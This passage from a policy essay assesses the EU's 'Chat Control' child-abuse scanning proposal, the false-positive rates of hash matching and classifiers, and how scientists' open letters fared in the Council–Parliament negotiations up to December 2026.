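The workshop experts recommended matching images against the list first and running a classifier only on those that don't match. This is sensible, but it does little for innocent users, because the classifier would still scan nearly every image.

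The best figures on grooming detection in actual use come from Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers. Its moderators took no action on 20 percent of the cases its software flagged in 2023 and 13 percent in 2024, counting both grooming and new images. These rates are much lower than a reader of the scientists' letter would expect. However, Yubo did not report how much grooming its software missed, and other services may not get the same results. If grooming were ten times rarer on WhatsApp, where people mostly write to friends and relatives, software whose flags were right 87 percent of the time on Yubo would be right only about 40 percent of the time there.

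The European Commission also cites a 2025 research review by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, in which methods for detecting grooming reached 92 percent accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, which is an almost useless measure for a rare crime. If one conversation in a million involved grooming, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9999 percent accurate. A detector that misjudged 8 percent of innocent conversations would raise 80 million false alarms per billion conversations. That is the closest any of these published figures comes to the letter's hundreds of millions, but no company could run a detector that way. It would set a stricter threshold and miss more abuse.

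Better software would correct some of these mistakes but not all. Troncoso's examples of harmless material that a classifier might flag include children on a beach, a skin condition that parents want a paediatrician to see, and messages between teenagers starting a relationship. A good enough model should recognise that the beach scene is harmless. The teenagers' messages are harder to classify, because an adult posing as a teenager tries to write what a teenager would write. Crocker and colleagues similarly note that when young people take pictures of themselves, nobody can tell from the image alone whether somebody coerced them.

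### What companies and the police report

Companies' published error rates are often less informative than they look. Meta reported 0.32 percent for 2023 and 0.12 percent for 2024, but it counted as errors only the items it restored after a user appealed. A wrongly accused user who did not appeal counts as a correct detection. The European Commission admitted in 2023 that such figures do not necessarily measure false positives in the statistical sense. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate.

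The number of reports is a better test of the scientists' largest estimates. NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, received about 951,000 reports concerning the EU in 2024, or 2,600 a day. Europol processed 1.1 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. A million false alarms a day would be more than NCMEC's EU reports for all of 2024. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023, and if it had wrongly flagged one in ten, its staff would have faced more than three million false alarms a day. Critics of PhotoDNA predicted a "false positive apocalypse", and the Canadian Centre is right that it never happened.

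However, today's reports come largely from matching known images on services where companies can read the content, and companies can discard obvious mistakes before reporting anything. The signatories of the July letter expected the new law to remove much of that discretion. Private messages sent through chat, messaging and e-mail services also produced a falling share of EU-related reports, from 68 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024, which explains why Johansson and Breyer could quote such different shares. The report numbers are therefore strong evidence against the scientists' estimates for existing scanning, but they don't show what would happen if a detection order required a classifier to check every message.

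Critics of the law often cite German police figures. Germany received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and its Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) reportedly found 48.3 percent of them, about 99,400, not criminally relevant. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, attributes an "actual error rate" of 50 to 75 percent to the German police and Johansson, and compares it with Yubo's figures. But the BKA's percentage is the share of reports received that were wrong. A false positive rate is the share of all innocent scanned messages that were wrongly flagged, which would be a tiny fraction.

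Some of the 99,400 cases may not have been software mistakes. American companies apply American legal definitions, and the Commission notes that some images show exploitation but are not criminal in the country that receives the report. Sweden told the Commission the same about some of its reports. NCMEC classed 51 percent of its 2022 reports as "informational", either because they contained too little information to start an investigation or because the image had gone viral and many people had already reported it. A scanner that flags a viral abuse image has worked correctly, even if the police can't act on the report.

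It matters little to the people reported whether the software misread a picture or German law is narrower than American law. Either way, the police received a report about something that was not a crime in Germany. The BKA's figure is a poor measure of how good the detectors are, but it is the best available measure of how often a report exposes somebody to suspicion without good reason, and nearly half is a very bad result.

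### The EU Centre as a filter

Johansson answered in her European Commission blog post that the new EU Centre would "act as a filter to make sure no false positives reach law enforcement". The Centre could improve on the German figures, because it would keep a common list of images confirmed as illegal in the EU, and the Commission blames some of the false alarms on the lack of one. But the draft required it to discard only manifestly unfounded reports, which is much less than Johansson promised. A report of a legal nude picture of a young-looking adult might still reach the police, because it may not be manifestly unfounded.

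The filter would also need enough reviewers. If each alert takes 30 seconds to review, two people could handle the 1,900 alerts a day that a false positive rate of one in a million produces in the illustrative example. At 0.1 percent, there would be a million alerts a day, requiring more than 1,000 people working eight hours every day. At the letter's hundreds of millions, the Centre would need hundreds of thousands of reviewers. The filter is therefore practical for known images but doubtful for classifiers, unless companies set the classifiers so strictly that they miss much of what they are looking for.

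Companies would do some of the reviewing themselves. Crocker and colleagues expect many to send the work to contractors, probably outside the EU to save money, which adds the risk that private pictures leak.

Even if review kept every false alarm from reaching the police, a stranger would still have to look at each picture to find out that it was innocent. The signatories of the July letter expected many of the false alarms to be intimate pictures that consenting adults had sent each other. The Canadian Centre argues that good procedures can prevent false positives from having consequences for innocent people, as they do with airport scanners and speed cameras. But having a contractor examine someone's nude photograph is already a consequence for that person, and correcting the mistake later can't undo it.

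### The forecast of 10 to 20 years

In 2023 the signatories did not expect anyone in the next 10 to 20 years to develop a system that could run on users' devices, detect known images reliably and avoid leaking illegal content. In their reply to Johansson, Troncoso and Preneel wrote that scientists also thought reliable detection of new images and grooming would not be feasible "in decades to come".

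For known images, the evidence so far supports the forecast. Deryck and colleagues found that PhotoDNA can be made to miss abuse images and to flag innocent ones, and that its hashes reveal the rough shapes in the original picture. Putting it on every phone would therefore fail the signatories' test on both reliability and leakage. Somebody may design a better hash, and the forecast still has another 7 to 17 years to run.

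The prediction about classifiers looks much weaker. The signatories based it partly on the claim that AI systems "lack context and common sense", and language models have since become far better at following context. The share of Yubo's alerts that were wrong fell by about a third in one year. Discord has released a free tool that can recognise both known and new abuse images, though the Commission reports only "positive results" and no error rates. This evidence doesn't show that a classifier on a phone could reach one false alarm in ten million, but it is a poor basis for predicting that none will for decades.

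In September 2025, more than 500 scientists repeated that current detectors would produce "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates", as quoted in Breyer's *Danger to Democracy*. The claim about false positives is hard to accept for known images, because hash matching seldom flags an innocent picture by accident. A company can also lower a classifier's false positive rate by accepting that it will miss more abuse. The claim is much stronger if it means that no classifier can keep both rates low enough under real conditions, and no company has published figures that would disprove that.

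## What became of the proposal, and how the scientists answered each draft

In April 2023, before the scientists wrote their first letter, the EU Council's Legal Service objected to the CSA Regulation, warning the member states' governments that searching the messages of people under no suspicion was unlawful. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports that the Legal Service raised the same objection to a compromise text three years later.

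The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), similarly concluded in a draft study that April that detection orders "would likely fail the proportionality test", meaning they would harm people's rights more than their purpose could justify. It accepted that compulsory searches for new images and grooming would help protect children, but found that they would violate users' rights and the EU's bans on general monitoring and general data retention.

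### Parliament's alternative

In November 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position. Under it, services would have to search only suspects' communications, and end-to-end encrypted services would be exempt. Each order would be a last resort and would need a judge's approval and a time limit, according to the Chinese edition of anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

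The idea of searching only suspects was older than the scientists' campaign. A study for Parliament's civil liberties committee had recommended it in 2021, according to The Progressive Post, a political magazine.

Parliament rewrote the Commission's proposal but kept compulsory detection orders, though only for suspects. Javier Zarzalejos, the Spanish conservative who leads Parliament's negotiators, has presented such orders as "a truly exceptional last resort instrument", according to Agence Europe's *‘CSAM’ Regulation*. Parliament's version gave the scientists much of what they wanted, though in 2023 they had asked for the law not to go forward at all. They were wrong to write in their letter of September 2024 that Parliament had "rejected" the proposal.

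### Narrower drafts and the same objection

The governments needed two more years to agree. The Council's presidency, which rotates among governments every six months, writes the compromise drafts. In spring 2024 Belgium held the presidency and tried to win support for compulsory scanning under the name "upload moderation". The scientists answered with a second letter in May. On 20 June Belgium became the fourth presidency to fail to reach an agreement, according to EDRi's *Joint statement on the future of the CSA Regulation* (2024). In that statement, EDRi and 48 other organisations asked for the proposal to be withdrawn.

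Hungary followed with a draft in August 2024 that limited compulsory detection to known material. This removed the classifiers, the scanners most likely to flag innocent people, but it still required client-side scanning on encrypted services. The scientists replied on 9 September with a letter that listed 304 signatories. Troncoso was one of its initiators. They still considered the plan disproportionate and ineffective, according to CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics to Oppose EU’s Proposed Child Sexual Abuse*.

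Another attempt at a compromise failed in May 2025. On 24 July Denmark circulated a draft that covered images, including new ones, and web links, but not text or audio. The scientists published their next letter in September, and the number of signatories grew quickly. heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control* reported about 400 from 33 countries. Help Net Security's later article, *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*, names Preneel among the signatories and Troncoso's institute among their employers. The count had passed 500 when TechRadar published *It's just smoke and mirrors*, as the governments were preparing to state their positions on 12 September.

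The signatories welcomed the draft's provisions for reporting and removing abuse material faster. They repeated their objections to classifiers and to scanning on phones, and noted that politicians, journalists and the police rely on encrypted apps. Signal had said it would leave the EU rather than scan its users' phones.

Narrower drafts never satisfied the scientists because their objection applied to any filter. In a passage quoted by Muffett, in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, they wrote that accurate detection for hundreds of millions of users was not feasible "independently of the specific filter". Searching for fewer things would not meet that objection. A government would have to give up the searches or restrict them to far fewer people.

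### Voluntary scanning and age checks

That autumn the Danish presidency dropped compulsory scanning from the proposal. A clarification of 13 November stated that the law did not impose "any detection obligations on providers", and the Council approved its position on 26 November. Companies could continue scanning voluntarily. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the critic Ken Macon, who doubted that the choice would be free, because the text would reward or penalise services depending on whether they scanned.

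Shortly before the governments' ambassadors were due to endorse the text, 18 academics published a commentary on it. The Max Planck Society names Troncoso as one of them. They warned of "high risks to society without clear benefits for children", as quoted by Breyer, in *EU ‘Chat Control’ Proposal Still Poses ‘High Risks’*.

In her interview with the Max Planck Society, Troncoso calls the end of blanket compulsory scanning "a major step forward". But she objects that the new text would let companies scan text messages and videos, whereas the previous draft covered only images and links. Because grooming can resemble innocent conversation, she expects a surge of false accusations, which would leave investigators less time for real cases.

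Troncoso's comparison with the previous draft overstates how new text scanning was. The Commission's 2022 proposal also covered text, and Yubo was already looking for grooming under the interim regulation. A smaller share of Yubo's alerts were wrong than her warning suggests. If scanning is truly voluntary, her argument about encryption is much weaker, because Signal can decline to scan.

She also opposes the age checks in the Council's text. Users would have to prove their age before downloading messaging apps, games with a chat function or social networks that the authorities classed as high-risk, and again before using those services or some of their features. Troncoso finds something wrong with every method:

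- Scanning an identity card reveals far more about a person than their age.
- Systems that protect privacy better may work only on certain devices. They also shut out people who cannot easily get official proof of age, such as migrants and children from disadvantaged families.
- Software that estimates age from a face, from behaviour or from browsing history needs even more personal data. It makes many mistakes and is biased against some minorities.

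Users can also evade the checks, for instance with a VPN that hides their country. Troncoso says people in the United Kingdom increasingly do this, and warns that children may end up on insecure services run by people who want to exploit them.

Her most convincing argument is against age estimation, which would require companies to collect intimate data about adults and children alike and would produce only a guess. Her argument that children would evade the checks is weaker, because a check that some children get round may still keep others away from dangerous strangers, and she gives no figures for how many would move to worse services. Parliament sided with her on compulsory age checks, which its negotiating position would remove.

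### The interim regulation lapses and returns

Parliament, the Council and the Commission began trilogues, the closed negotiations that settle the text of an EU law, on 9 December 2025. A few days earlier, Magnus Brunner, who had succeeded Johansson as commissioner, told members of Parliament that he preferred their position to the Council's. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control: EU Commissioner backs Parliament line on targeted monitoring*, he called the Council's position "a compromise of a compromise of a compromise" but still liked the Commission's own proposal best.

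Meanwhile the interim regulation was about to expire. The EU had extended it once, but in March 2026 Parliament refused to do so again.

In *Jednání o ChatControl*, written for a Czech digital rights group, Trojánek (2026) recounts that Parliament first rejected blanket scanning and that supporters of scanning then used an unusual procedural move to force a new vote. Later that month, according to Breyer, as quoted by Tsai, Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by one vote. The exemption lapsed in early April, but Meister reports that companies kept scanning without it.

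In July, the EU revived the exemption, which still does not cover encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). It now runs until 3 April 2028. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, attributes the revival to a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The renewal removed much of the pressure to agree on the permanent law quickly, because voluntary scanning would stay legal even if the talks failed.

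### What the negotiators still disagree about

By late May 2026 the three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law. Meister concludes that this should rule out client-side scanning, which Troncoso had opposed since 2021.

The remaining dispute is about unencrypted messages. Parliament wants to be able to compel companies to search suspects' messages, but only for known images and with a judge's approval. The Council rejects compulsion but wants to let companies search everyone's messages if they choose. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in the Chinese edition of anoni.net's article, shows that the governments disagree about what voluntary scanning should cover. At least nine want it to cover known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images.

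The governments doubt that Parliament's plan to search only suspects would achieve much. The police can already demand a suspect's data from a company, and the Council fears that the plan would uncover less abuse than companies find now. The Council's concern is serious, because such a search is unlikely to expose an abuser whom nobody suspects. Spain's representative made a weaker argument, citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish organisation had found on TikTok. If those videos were public, they have little relevance to private messages, and the negotiators hardly disagree about searching public content.

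Parliament's negotiators mainly make legal arguments. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate Party member who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and not survive in court. The Council's Legal Service supports her on private messages, so the governments can't easily dismiss her position as stubbornness.

At the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, negotiators settled the tasks of the EU Centre but did not agree on private messages. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026), Ireland's presidency had suggested tying searches to "search plans", in which companies would apparently describe their technology and their safeguards against mistakes. A search could target specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. Even the German negotiators did not understand what a search plan was. The wording was also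 broad enough that a "part" of a social network could mean its entire chat function.

In November, according to the German cable, the Irish presidency considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups, though it denied having contacted them. On 1 December, the French news outlet Contexte published a leaked document with a new Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan on users' phones (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The proposal would not oblige Signal to do anything, but it would reopen the one issue on which the scientists seemed to have prevailed.

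Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, expected the ambassadors to vote on a negotiating mandate on 2 December. Reuter wrote that evening that they had met, but did not report a result. The negotiators planned to finish at the next trilogue on 8 December, though Reuter considered this far from certain. They were also discussing combining permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, arguing that adding further measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise.

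Ireland had reason to hurry because Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January, has reportedly said that it will not spend energy on the law. Henrik Alexandersson, who writes for the Swedish campaign site Femte juli, attributes this claim to an unnamed source in Brussels. The same source told him that the Council was discussing whether to abandon the law if it could make voluntary scanning permanent instead.

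### The letter of December 2026

The scientists published another letter a week before the planned final round. It had 594 signatories on 1 December, according to The Brussels Times (*Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026), and more than 650 by the following evening, according to Alvy (*Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, 2026). Neither report mentions Troncoso, so it is unclear whether she signed.

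Much of the letter repeats earlier arguments. The signatories compare routine scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. They warn that companies and authorities could store wrongly flagged pictures for years and pass them on to organisations such as NCMEC. They also warn that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people, though matching known images has a far lower error rate. They call image matching "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", a criticism that is better supported when it concerns deliberate attacks.

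The scientists' recommendation has changed more than their arguments. In 2023 they wanted the EU to drop the proposal. Now they support Parliament's position that only suspects identified by a judicial authority should have their communications analysed, never a whole service or area. This makes it harder to accuse them of offering no alternative, but it also commits them to a plan that, as the governments point out, would probably find fewer cases than companies find today.

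### Whether the letters changed the outcome

Politicians cite the letters. On 2 December, Petra Steger, a member of the European Parliament for the Austrian Freedom Party (FPÖ), said in a party press release that the new letter confirmed her years of criticism (FPÖ, 2026). But Steger already opposed the law, so her statement shows only that the letter was useful to her.

A leaked memo from November 2025 is more suggestive. According to Breyer, Italy found the Council's text difficult to support because it feared that governments would extend scanning to other crimes. Troncoso had been warning of this since 2021, but so had many campaign groups, and nothing shows where Italy got the idea.

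The legal objections are more likely to have shaped Parliament's position. They came before the first letter, lawyers have kept repeating them, and Gregorová gives them as the reason for Parliament's firmness. In the Council, disagreement among the governments was enough to block one presidency after another. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026), Breyer thanks civil society for helping to prevent a deal in September, but he is a campaigner himself and has an interest in believing that campaigns work.

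In 2024 DOTEurope, an association of internet companies, published a legal opinion, *Prevention and combating CSA*, which held that voluntary detection could be part of the solution under appropriate conditions. The Council's 2025 position is closer to that view than to anything the scientists had asked for.

The scientists most plausibly influenced the negotiators on encryption. Their argument that scanning on phones defeats the purpose of encryption explains why the negotiators provisionally exempted encrypted services in particular, whereas the lawyers' objection to searching people who are under no suspicion applies to Gmail as much as to Signal. *Bugs in our Pockets*, which Troncoso co-wrote, set out the encryption argument in detail before the Commission made its proposal. Signal and the civil liberties groups made the same argument, and ARTICLE 19 quoted the paper in support in its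 statement of May 2022. Troncoso may therefore have had more effect through the paper than through the letters.

The letters seem to have persuaded few governments that the scanners were inaccurate. The Council put text scanning back into its draft two months after more than 500 scientists called the detectors unreliable, and a year later France and Hungary still treated grooming detection as a condition of any deal.
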